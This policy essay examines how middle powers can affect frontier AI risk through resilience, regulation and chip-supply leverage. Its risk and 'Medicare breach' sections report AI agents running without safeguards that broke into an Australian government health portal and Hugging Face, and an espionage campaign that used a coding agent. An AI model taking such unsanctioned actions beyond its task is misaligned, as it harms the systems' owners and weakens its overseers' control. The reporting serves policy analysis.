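# How far states outside the AI lead can influence frontier AI risk: sovereign investment, alliances, hedging and coordination

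## Which states lead in frontier AI, what the risks are, and two ways to influence them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan an experiment, whereas earlier systems each did one job. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, but the dangers reach every country. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, describes all the signatories as "arguably" middle powers. Analysts disagree on whether middle powers can change the danger or only protect themselves from it.

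### Leading states, non-leading states and middle powers

The frontier moves with every new model, so lawmakers tend to define it by a fixed amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. Of those it examined, France and Canada come closest. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of computing power put both below the threshold. The United States and China are the two leading states, and all others are non-leading states.

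"Middle power" is harder to define. Scholars of international relations used the term long before AI and never agreed on its meaning. Some define it by material and military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international institutions, or how a country's diplomats describe it. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* counts perhaps ten or fifteen members of the G20 as easy cases, but others are harder to classify. Brazil and India belong on the list, though some people in both countries aspire to great-power status. Russia has a weak economy and depends on China, yet it sees itself as a nuclear-armed superpower.

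Writers on AI use the term "middle power" more narrowly, but they also disagree about its meaning. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, includes the EU and economies that share its outlook, among them Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia and Britain. A Chatham House paper on national AI strategies defines middle powers as those that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, deployment and governance. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht's use of the term for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders, but object that wealth is the wrong test. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

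The paper defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model. Its market, regional influence or regulatory activity still gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. The twenty jurisdictions the paper selects range from Kenya to France and include the EU.

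If middle powers are defined as a club of rich, like-minded economies, they might agree on a policy quickly, but the group would leave out large markets and several active legislators. A group that includes Singapore, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates has more reach but less in common. A broad definition best suits the question of influence. It counts as a middle power any non-leading state, or the EU, with enough industry, market size or institutional capacity to have some influence on AI. The definition includes industry because a country can matter through what its factories make, as Taiwan does with chips, even if its regulators do little. Most of the world's states fall outside even this definition, though they face the same dangers.

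### How far the two leaders are ahead

The best data is on compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and analysis from the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate where the chips went. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

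Even that figure overstates their control, because a chip's owner may be based in another country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. When Google builds a data centre in Germany, the chips count towards Germany's share, but an American company controls them.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud firms, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That count omits chips smuggled in against American export rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip, through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

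The ranking is similar by number of notable models, but the gap between the two leaders is smaller. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand and keeps adding to it, so the totals change. South Korea's science ministry later reported 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea, figures that appear in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings.

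"Notable" is also a looser term than "frontier", since a model can make the list for high citation rates or historical significance. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg weights the models in the same database by the computation used to train them, and the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. So although South Korea has produced notable models, they are small compared with the largest American and Chinese ones.

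Private investment is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI estimates that private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, of which $285.9 billion (83%) went to the United States. Europe received $20.9 billion, including $5.9 billion for the United Kingdom, and Japan received $1.1 billion. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses a different database and covers only venture capital. It puts American firms' share of the worldwide total at about 75%, the EU's at 6%, and China's and the United Kingdom's at 5% each.

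Neither measure includes what large companies spend out of their own revenue. Brookings expects the capital spending of five American firms to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while a typical national programme is in the low billions.

China counts as a leading state because of its state funding and the quality of its models, rather than its private AI investment, which was $12.4 billion in 2025, less than Europe's. Stanford HAI notes that the private investment figures exclude Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Chinese models have also stayed close to American ones in performance. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Such a gap in performance scores is a rough guide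 at best, but no developer in a third country has come as close.

These figures describe who buys chips and builds models, but not who can make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

### Misuse, loss of control and concentration of power

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person or government deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Policy discussion centres on cyber attacks and on biological weapons, where many fear that a model could supply expertise an attacker lacks. Schwab and colleagues call it "uplift" when advanced AI significantly increases the ability of states or others to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyber attacks are the more immediate worry for many governments; Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity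 after recent leaps in AI models. The attacker need not live in the country that built the model. If the developer has released an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are published, anyone with the hardware can run it and no supplier can switch it off.

Loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user, covers AI systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, that evade human oversight, or that improve themselves in a repeating cycle. Tests have shown early signs of it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such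 events in ten evaluation runs. These incidents are evidence that present systems sometimes exceed their instructions, but much weaker evidence about whether people could permanently lose control of a superintelligence, the extreme case in which AI greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

Concentration of power is a danger even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Brookings warns that dependence can turn into subordination, and that a country that runs its hospitals, factories and armed forces on foreign AI "may retain formal sovereignty while losing practical control". In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman likewise argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. In the extreme case, one state could gain a decisive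 strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others.

### Influence on development and influence on exposure

A government can try to change how, how fast or under what safeguards companies build and release frontier AI. That is influence on development. Or it can try to change how much harm reaches its own country once a dangerous system exists, which is influence on exposure. A simple formula separates the two:

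*expected harm to a country = P × R × D*

Here P is the chance that someone builds and releases a dangerous system, R is the chance that the harm then reaches the country, and D is the size of the damage if it does. Influence on development lowers P, and influence on exposure lowers R or D. For instance, a hospital network can lower R by closing its security holes and D by keeping backups that let it reopen within a day.

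Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 20%, R is 50% and D is €100 billion. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 × €100 billion, or €10 billion. One government focuses on development and, being a small player, cuts P by 0.5% of its value, from 20% to 19.9%. Its expected harm falls by €50 million, to €9.95 billion. Another government in the same position focuses on defence and cuts R by 20% of its value, from 50% to 40%. Its expected harm falls by €2 billion, to €8 billion, which is forty times the first government's reduction. This ratio doesn't depend on the starting values, because the factors multiply and a 20% cut in any one of them cuts the product by 20%.

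The comparison changes if other countries' gains count, because a lower P protects everyone, while better defences in one country mostly protect that country. Take a state that bears 1% of the world's expected harm. Cutting its own expected harm by 20% through better defences removes 0.2% of the world total, while cutting P by 0.5% removes 0.5%. Work on development is therefore two and a half times as valuable for the world, but still forty times less valuable for the state that pays for it. As with other public goods, such as a stable climate, each country has reason to leave the work to others. Countries also have reason to act together, since a group that bears 30% of the world's harm keeps 30% of the benefit.

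Countries may be unable to defend themselves against some risks. If a superintelligence escaped human control, or if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, better firewalls in Norway or Kenya would probably achieve nothing. R would be 100% whatever the country did, so it could no longer cut its exposure by 20%. The formula would become P × D, and since the country could not change D either, it could reduce its risk only by lowering P. Even a 0.5% cut in P would do more than any spending on protection.

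That does not settle how a country should divide its effort, because it faces both kinds of risk. With the same invented percentages, suppose that half of a country's expected harm comes from dangers that no defence can stop. The defensive programme still removes 20% of the other half, or 10% of the total, while the work on development removes 0.5%. If the country counts only harm to itself, the work on development reduces more harm only when more than 97.5% of the expected harm is beyond defence. Someone who thinks that loss of control could kill everyone may well accept a share that high, because the damage would far outweigh all the other harm, but someone who expects mainly cyber attacks and fraud will not. The result depends just as much on the 0.5%. If a state could cut P by 5%, the threshold would drop to 75%.

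### The options

A state can accept that frontier AI will be developed and focus on protecting itself, for example by strengthening its cyber defences. If its firms control a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few others can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace, it can restrict their sales through export controls, which require suppliers to get a government licence before selling to foreign customers. A state or bloc with a large market can admit only models that meet safety requirements, such as pre-release testing and independent audits. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose both in an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

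Governments can also invest in sovereign AI, meaning chips, data centres, models and skills that a state fully or partly controls, either alone or by sharing costs in a club of the kind ECFR recommends. Alliance dependence means relying on one leading state for access to frontier AI and for protection from its dangers. Hedging means keeping several suppliers or partners, at some cost, so that a state can bear losing one. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led Pax Silica group and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Non-leading states can press for an agreement that binds the United States and China, with verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply. Or they can form a coalition that sets rules and builds institutions without waiting for either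 country.

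## The case that other states cannot steer development and should protect themselves

Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier AI development and instead prepare for its effects. Leicht addresses AI safety advocates (the funders, researchers and policy groups that work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI). Because frontier development happens in the United States and China, many of these advocates have tried to influence it through other countries. They have backed safety laws in the EU and the UK, lobbied governments to press Washington and Beijing, and sought signatories for a treaty. Leicht thinks this approach was always doubtful and no longer works.

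Leicht's criticism extends to rules that formally apply only to products on sale. A European testing requirement, for example, governs who may enter the European market, but a developer won't build a separate model for Europe, so it changes how it develops the model it sells everywhere. Leicht counts relying on this "Brussels effect" as an attempt to influence development.

### Why Leicht expects outside pressure to fail

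He argues that foreign rules of this kind work best when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials negotiate the details, companies build up compliance departments, and by the time opposition forms, the rules are hard to remove. He suggests that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, succeeded this way. But the opposition starts earlier with each further law, before companies have settled into complying.

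Heads of government have since come to care about AI, and they hesitate to leave it to technical bodies. Foreign regulation of technology companies has also become contentious, as the US administration watches closely for attempts to compel American firms. If a European rule became a real burden, Leicht expects the developer to enlist the administration's help and use its own economic weight to get around it. European governments know they risk retaliation, so they choose their disputes carefully. Leicht doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more welcoming.

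Leicht sees the repeated delays to the EU AI Act as a sign of this weakness. He is more dismissive of the call at the United Nations for "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross, because the UN cannot force a major power to do anything.

Leicht also thinks attempts to steer development do harm. In Washington, opponents can brand safety proposals as European-style, and American advocates must then answer the charge of importing foreign government. Advocates who announce that they are using treaties to constrain the United States make such treaties harder to get, including ones that might have constrained it without saying so. In their own countries, these advocates ask governments to use their limited leverage over Washington for the whole world's benefit. Some have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models for fear of adding another competitor to the race, which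 looks disloyal to officials worried about their country's decline. Leicht's extreme example is a plan by two campaign groups, Conjecture and ControlAI, for a coalition that would threaten an ally's digital infrastructure. He thinks the plan is unsellable because it is honest about what success would take.

Even someone who accepts long odds has to consider what else the safety movement could do with the few people and little money it has. Advocates who lose credibility over regulation also lose it on other subjects, including ones where governments would welcome their expertise.

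Leicht is an experienced observer, but he offers little evidence for some of these judgements. He gives no data on how much the "European-style" label has hurt American safety bills, and no case in which Washington punished a country over an AI rule. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a very effective tool, but doubts whether the EU would enforce it against a developer that resisted.

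### What he would have middle powers do instead

Leicht's first priority is resilience against misuse. He expects criminals to target rich populations whose governments are slow to prepare, so middle powers may be harmed first and most severely. Those governments also have a stronger reason than the US to fund protection. If American officials become worried about misuse, they may try to regulate the models. In his view, European officials can't do that, so they would have to fund protective technology for their own populations. Other countries could then use it too, which would lower global risk. Europe's rearmament provides a budget and a political justification for such projects.

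Middle powers would also need to protect themselves against economic disempowerment. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. In a middle power, the wages disappear but the revenue goes to American developers. Leicht says people can joke about a growth gap of 3% a year, but a gap of 10% threatens a country's existence. If two economies start at the same size and only one grows, after a decade it will be 34% larger than the other at 3% a year, or 2.6 times as large at 10%.

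In the worst case Leicht describes in *The Awareness Gap*, a country loses its automatable jobs to foreign competition without adopting AI widely itself. It would have neither the tax revenue to support people nor the productivity gains to make up for the loss. He considers mass poverty harmful enough to concern safety advocates directly. The harm could also spread, since falling prospects have often led to unrest, migration and aggressive nationalism.

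He is less specific about the remedy, but argues that governments should bargain for chips and access to models early, while they still have something to offer. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy supply to negotiate a change in American rules on chip exports.

The third aim is a stable international order. New military technology spreads unevenly, and a state may attack because it has a temporary advantage or fears losing its chance. A regional war could cut supply chains or upset a fragile peace between the United States and China, leaving the two leaders to develop superintelligence in worse conditions. Leicht also fears that a middle power in severe decline might try to halt AI progress by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, or accept Chinese infrastructure on terms that tie it to China for decades. Governments that plan early are less likely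 to become so desperate.

He sees one way a middle power might eventually influence frontier development, which is by first growing strong in pursuit of its own interests. He has since proposed a joint frontier project among such states.

### What resilience consists of

Most official advice on AI-enabled attacks is to do ordinary computer security faster. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so an organisation's assumptions about risk can go out of date within months. Cyber Daily lists the agencies' five recommendations: disconnect systems that don't need to face the internet,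 install patches sooner, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse the response to a breach.

In the formula for expected harm, the first four measures mostly lower R, the chance that an attack gets through, and rehearsal lowers D, the damage if it does. These measures have drawbacks besides their cost. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept that online services will sometimes go down briefly because staff are patching in a hurry or a patch is faulty. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends isolating old systems that have no replacement ready, where operations allow.

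None of this requires a frontier model. Agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to an official Australian advisory quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The cost is also modest. The Australian government commits an extra A$89.3 million over four years to the next stage of its cyber strategy in the Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future*, while a typical national AI programme costs billions of dollars.

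Evidence on how attackers get in supports this emphasis. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, find that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They describe an espionage campaign that the American developer Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. In the AI-run campaigns observed so far, attackers have relied on unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services.

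AI makes such weaknesses more dangerous because attempts are now cheap. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. At that price, an organisation can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack. In July, British and American government testers tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it six or seven times in ten, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed it once in ten.

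Good maintenance has limits, because nobody can install a patch that doesn't yet exist. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be AI systems finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Weekly patching offers little protection when flaws can be exploited that quickly, though isolating a system still helps.

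States can take the same approach to biosecurity, where the threat is an attacker who uses a model to help make a pathogen. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders and customers, laboratories can look for new pathogens in wastewater, and governments can stockpile masks and keep vaccine factories ready. Early detection and stockpiles protect people wherever the pathogen came from. Screening by one country is less effective, because an attacker can order from another country that doesn't require it.

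Incident reporting gives defenders information that may be known only to the developer. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced steps to make the country more resilient to AI risks, including stronger cyber defences for the government. Chatham House reports that the steps also include considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents. Australia had recently had problems because it lacked such a law.

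### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was using an unreleased agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on its server without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

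Nobody in Australia noticed the incident, which OpenAI had recorded internally by 12 August, during a review it began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the company formally notified his government. OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, by email to a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

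Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low, and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about it on 19 September. Meanwhile, a minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publish the news first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish without mutual agreement.

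Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and called it "obviously unacceptable", though the portal was a dated system that held non-sensitive statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

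Australia had little legal recourse. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, until staff took the portal offline. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it emailed Services Australia, and the last 5 while the agency found and checked the message. A reporting law could have removed most of the 29 days. To shorten the first 54, the agency would have had to detect the intrusion itself, or OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely.

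An earlier national audit had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents as only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. In line with Leicht's argument, better maintenance and monitoring might well have stopped this agent or exposed it sooner.

The government has since gone beyond building resilience. On 10 November it announced a new AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Frontier companies that want to operate in Australia would have to report incidents rapidly, let outsiders evaluate their models, manage serious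 risks and publish their safety frameworks. They would also have to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

A condition like that counts as an attempt to influence development under Leicht's own definition. Australia could hardly avoid such an attempt, because the harm came from an unreleased model during testing, so a rule about products on sale would not have covered it.

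The plan has no legal force yet. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027 and has not said which companies or models it would cover. It also has reasons to be lenient, since it wants AI companies to invest in the country. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI is helping to build a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. Leicht's prediction about enforcement will remain untested until a regulator tries to penalise an American developer that objects.

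OpenAI has already changed some practices. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had just alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. These changes can't be credited to Australia alone, since OpenAI was also under pressure over Hugging Face. Still, Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting.

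### Loss of control and the price of influence

Resilience can stop an agent that exploits an old web portal, but it would probably do nothing against a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Leicht's answer is mostly political. He acknowledges that some advocates see reducing existential risk as every small country's first national interest, and replies that nobody has had much success persuading governments of it. That is a reason to expect governments to neglect the danger, but it doesn't make the danger smaller. His point about stability is more relevant, because leaders who aren't managing a war have more room for caution. But this effect is indirect and depends on leaders using that room.

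Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can contain models on its own infrastructure. Australia can contain the agents its agencies run. But it had no control over the environment in which OpenAI ran its agent, so for that part of the risk it depends on the developer being careful or obeying rules.

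Leicht is also inconsistent about whether influence is impossible or just too damaging to attempt. He sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. Yet he says that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", and that using it would be economically suicidal. *The Awareness Gap* lists ways desperate middle powers might slow AI down, including export controls on machinery from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. The Emirates did get Washington to change a rule, although they were asking for more chips and American companies stood to profit.

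A government should put no resources into influence if it is impossible. If influence is possible but burdensome, the decision depends on what the government asks for, how many others share the burden, and how bad it expects the danger to be. A duty to report incidents is a light burden for a developer, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. A demand to halt a training run would meet far more resistance, and Leicht's warning about retaliation applies mainly to demands of that kind.

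The choice is also less stark for governments than for the advocates Leicht addresses. A government employs both diplomats and security engineers, so it can pursue a treaty and advise on hospital security at the same time, while a small movement may have to choose. Australia signed the autumn 2026 statement calling for controls on frontier models while its agencies were fixing their websites. Britain did not sign, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed the country to leading work on a global AI agreement in his speech to the UN General Assembly. Both governments are putting some diplomatic effort into influence, though neither has yet risked a serious dispute with Washington over it.

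## Leverage from the chip supply chain

Leicht concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage over frontier AI, but he thinks using it would ruin them. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in a study of the legal contest over chips, are more confident about Europe. They argue that it has "great leverage" because the Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced lithography machines. American companies design most AI chips, but none can produce one without suppliers in the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

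### How an AI chip is made

After a company such as Nvidia designs a chip, a factory (a "fab") builds it on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer's coating of photoresist, which softens where the light hits it. The fab washes away the softened resist, etches the uncovered areas with a corrosive chemical, strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

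Printing finer patterns on a chip requires light of a shorter wavelength. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the two main types of lithography machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and can produce chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and produce chips from the 5-nanometre generation down. ASML makes every EUV machine, and its only competitor in DUV immersion machines is Japan's Nikon.

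German companies make two essential parts of an EUV machine. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. Only Zeiss can make these mirrors. The light comes from drops of tin that a powerful laser heats to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Trumpf builds the laser, and Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source around it.

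Japan's strength is spread over many products. Its companies supply materials such as photoresist and blank wafers, and Tokyo Electron makes machines that deposit and etch thin layers.

Taiwan dominates chip fabrication. Taiwan's TSMC earned 72.5% of global revenue from making chips designed by other firms in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*. South Korea's Samsung earned 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These figures include chips for phones and cars, so they understate TSMC's share of leading AI chip production.

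An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the same quarter, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The two Korean companies together earn more than four-fifths of the revenue.

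### What a supply cut would stop, and when

A government that withheld supplies couldn't halt a training run, because chips already in data centres would keep working, but it could slow the growth of computing power. If a developer planned to double its stock of chips every year and no new ones arrived, it would have half its planned compute after one year and a quarter after two.

A refusal by TSMC would take effect soonest. New AI chips would almost stop arriving once customers had received those already in packaging and transit. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines are running at full capacity, and its largest contract rival has less than a tenth of its revenue, so no other manufacturer has enough spare capacity to replace it. TSMC's own expansion abroad could eventually weaken Taiwan's leverage. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* reports that the company is building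 about twenty factories worldwide, has expanded into Arizona and is considering Texas. A Taiwanese export ban wouldn't directly stop a factory in Arizona, though it might still need engineers and supplies from Taiwan.

If South Korea withheld HBM, unfinished processors would pile up waiting for memory. Micron has 25% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory that HBM stacks, so it could convert some of its ordinary DRAM production to HBM. But Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* reports that demand already exceeds what the three big producers can supply. A halt in Japanese materials would affect cars and phones as well as AI once the fabs' stocks ran out.

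ASML's machines are further from the finished product, so withholding new ones would take longer to affect chip supply. TSMC would keep the machines it has but couldn't expand as planned. ASML builds about 70 EUV machines a year and already expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned capacity.

Withdrawing maintenance would do more damage. Without ASML's servicing, Chinese fabs would start to get fewer usable chips from each wafer within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That estimate is for DUV machines, and the more complex EUV machines might deteriorate sooner.

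Replacing ASML would probably take many years. Dylan cites estimates that EUV research cost tens of billions of dollars, and the light source alone has more than 450,000 components. Engineers have much of the knowledge from working on the machines. Canon has invested for years in an alternative that stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but hasn't solved stamp wear.

China is the best evidence of how a buyer copes with being cut off, since its chipmakers have had to work without EUV machines since 2019. They bought DUV machines instead and now have at least 340, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. They can make AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend 950 by exposing each wafer several times, but industry insiders put the yield at only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Chinese toolmakers have also raised their share of the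 domestic market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

So the restrictions made Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive without stopping production. China also had time to prepare. IO+ reports that the country's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. American companies and their suppliers would find it harder to stockpile EUV machines, because ASML can't build enough to meet current demand. But they already own many, and could spend far more on a replacement.

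### American parts and American law

ASML depends on American technology as much as American chip companies depend on its machines. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which funded early research on EUV lithography. The light source comes from San Diego, and ASML also relies on inspection tools from its subsidiary in San Jose and on a large research site in Connecticut. American designers use American software to design the chips that control the machines.

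The US uses these connections to control goods that foreign companies make abroad. A foreign product normally comes under US export controls if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The foreign direct product rule also lets the US Commerce Department control a foreign product made with American technology or software, even if it contains few American parts. A Dutch company may therefore need an American licence to ship a Dutch machine to China.

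The rule lets Washington forbid a sale but not order one, so it couldn't compel ASML to resume EUV shipments to Taiwan if the Dutch government stopped them. Washington could, however, withhold the light source, which would stop ASML from building EUV machines for anyone. Dylan calls the likely result "mutually assured destruction at best", since the United States could also retaliate through finance or security.

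An effective export ban would lose ASML a large share of its revenue, even without retaliation. The United States accounts for only 12.5% of that revenue, according to the German investors' page *ASML Aktie* (2026), but a ban on American buyers alone would barely affect AI because Taiwanese and Korean fabs make most of the chips and memory. The ban would also have to include Taiwan (25.5%) and South Korea (25%), for a total of 63% of revenue. Another *ASML Aktie* article gives the company's 2026 sales forecast as €44–45 billion, so the loss would be about €28 billion a year. This is a rough figure because the regional shares may come from an earlier period.

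Taiwan would risk even more. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Taiwan also relies on American support to deter an attack by China. Withholding chips from the United States would anger the only power likely to help defend the island, and might remove one of America's reasons to do so. South Korea has a similar problem because American forces help deter North Korea.

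Japan depends on the United States for its AI hardware as well as its security. Brookings notes that Noetra, Japan's project to build models for robotics and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

### The Dutch and Japanese export controls

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The United States went further in October 2022, restricting sales of eleven types of American chipmaking equipment to China and urging its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington couldn't simply impose such changes because "the Americans need us too."

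In January 2023 the two governments reached an unpublished deal, and in June the Netherlands began to require export licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines. Japan also restricted chipmaking equipment that year. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) says that the United States persuaded Japan to act, despite fears in Tokyo that Beijing would retaliate and Japanese firms would lose Chinese customers. Publicly, Japan's minister said the controls weren't aimed at any country, while the American ambassador called them "another win", according to China Focus' *The Alliance Tax*.

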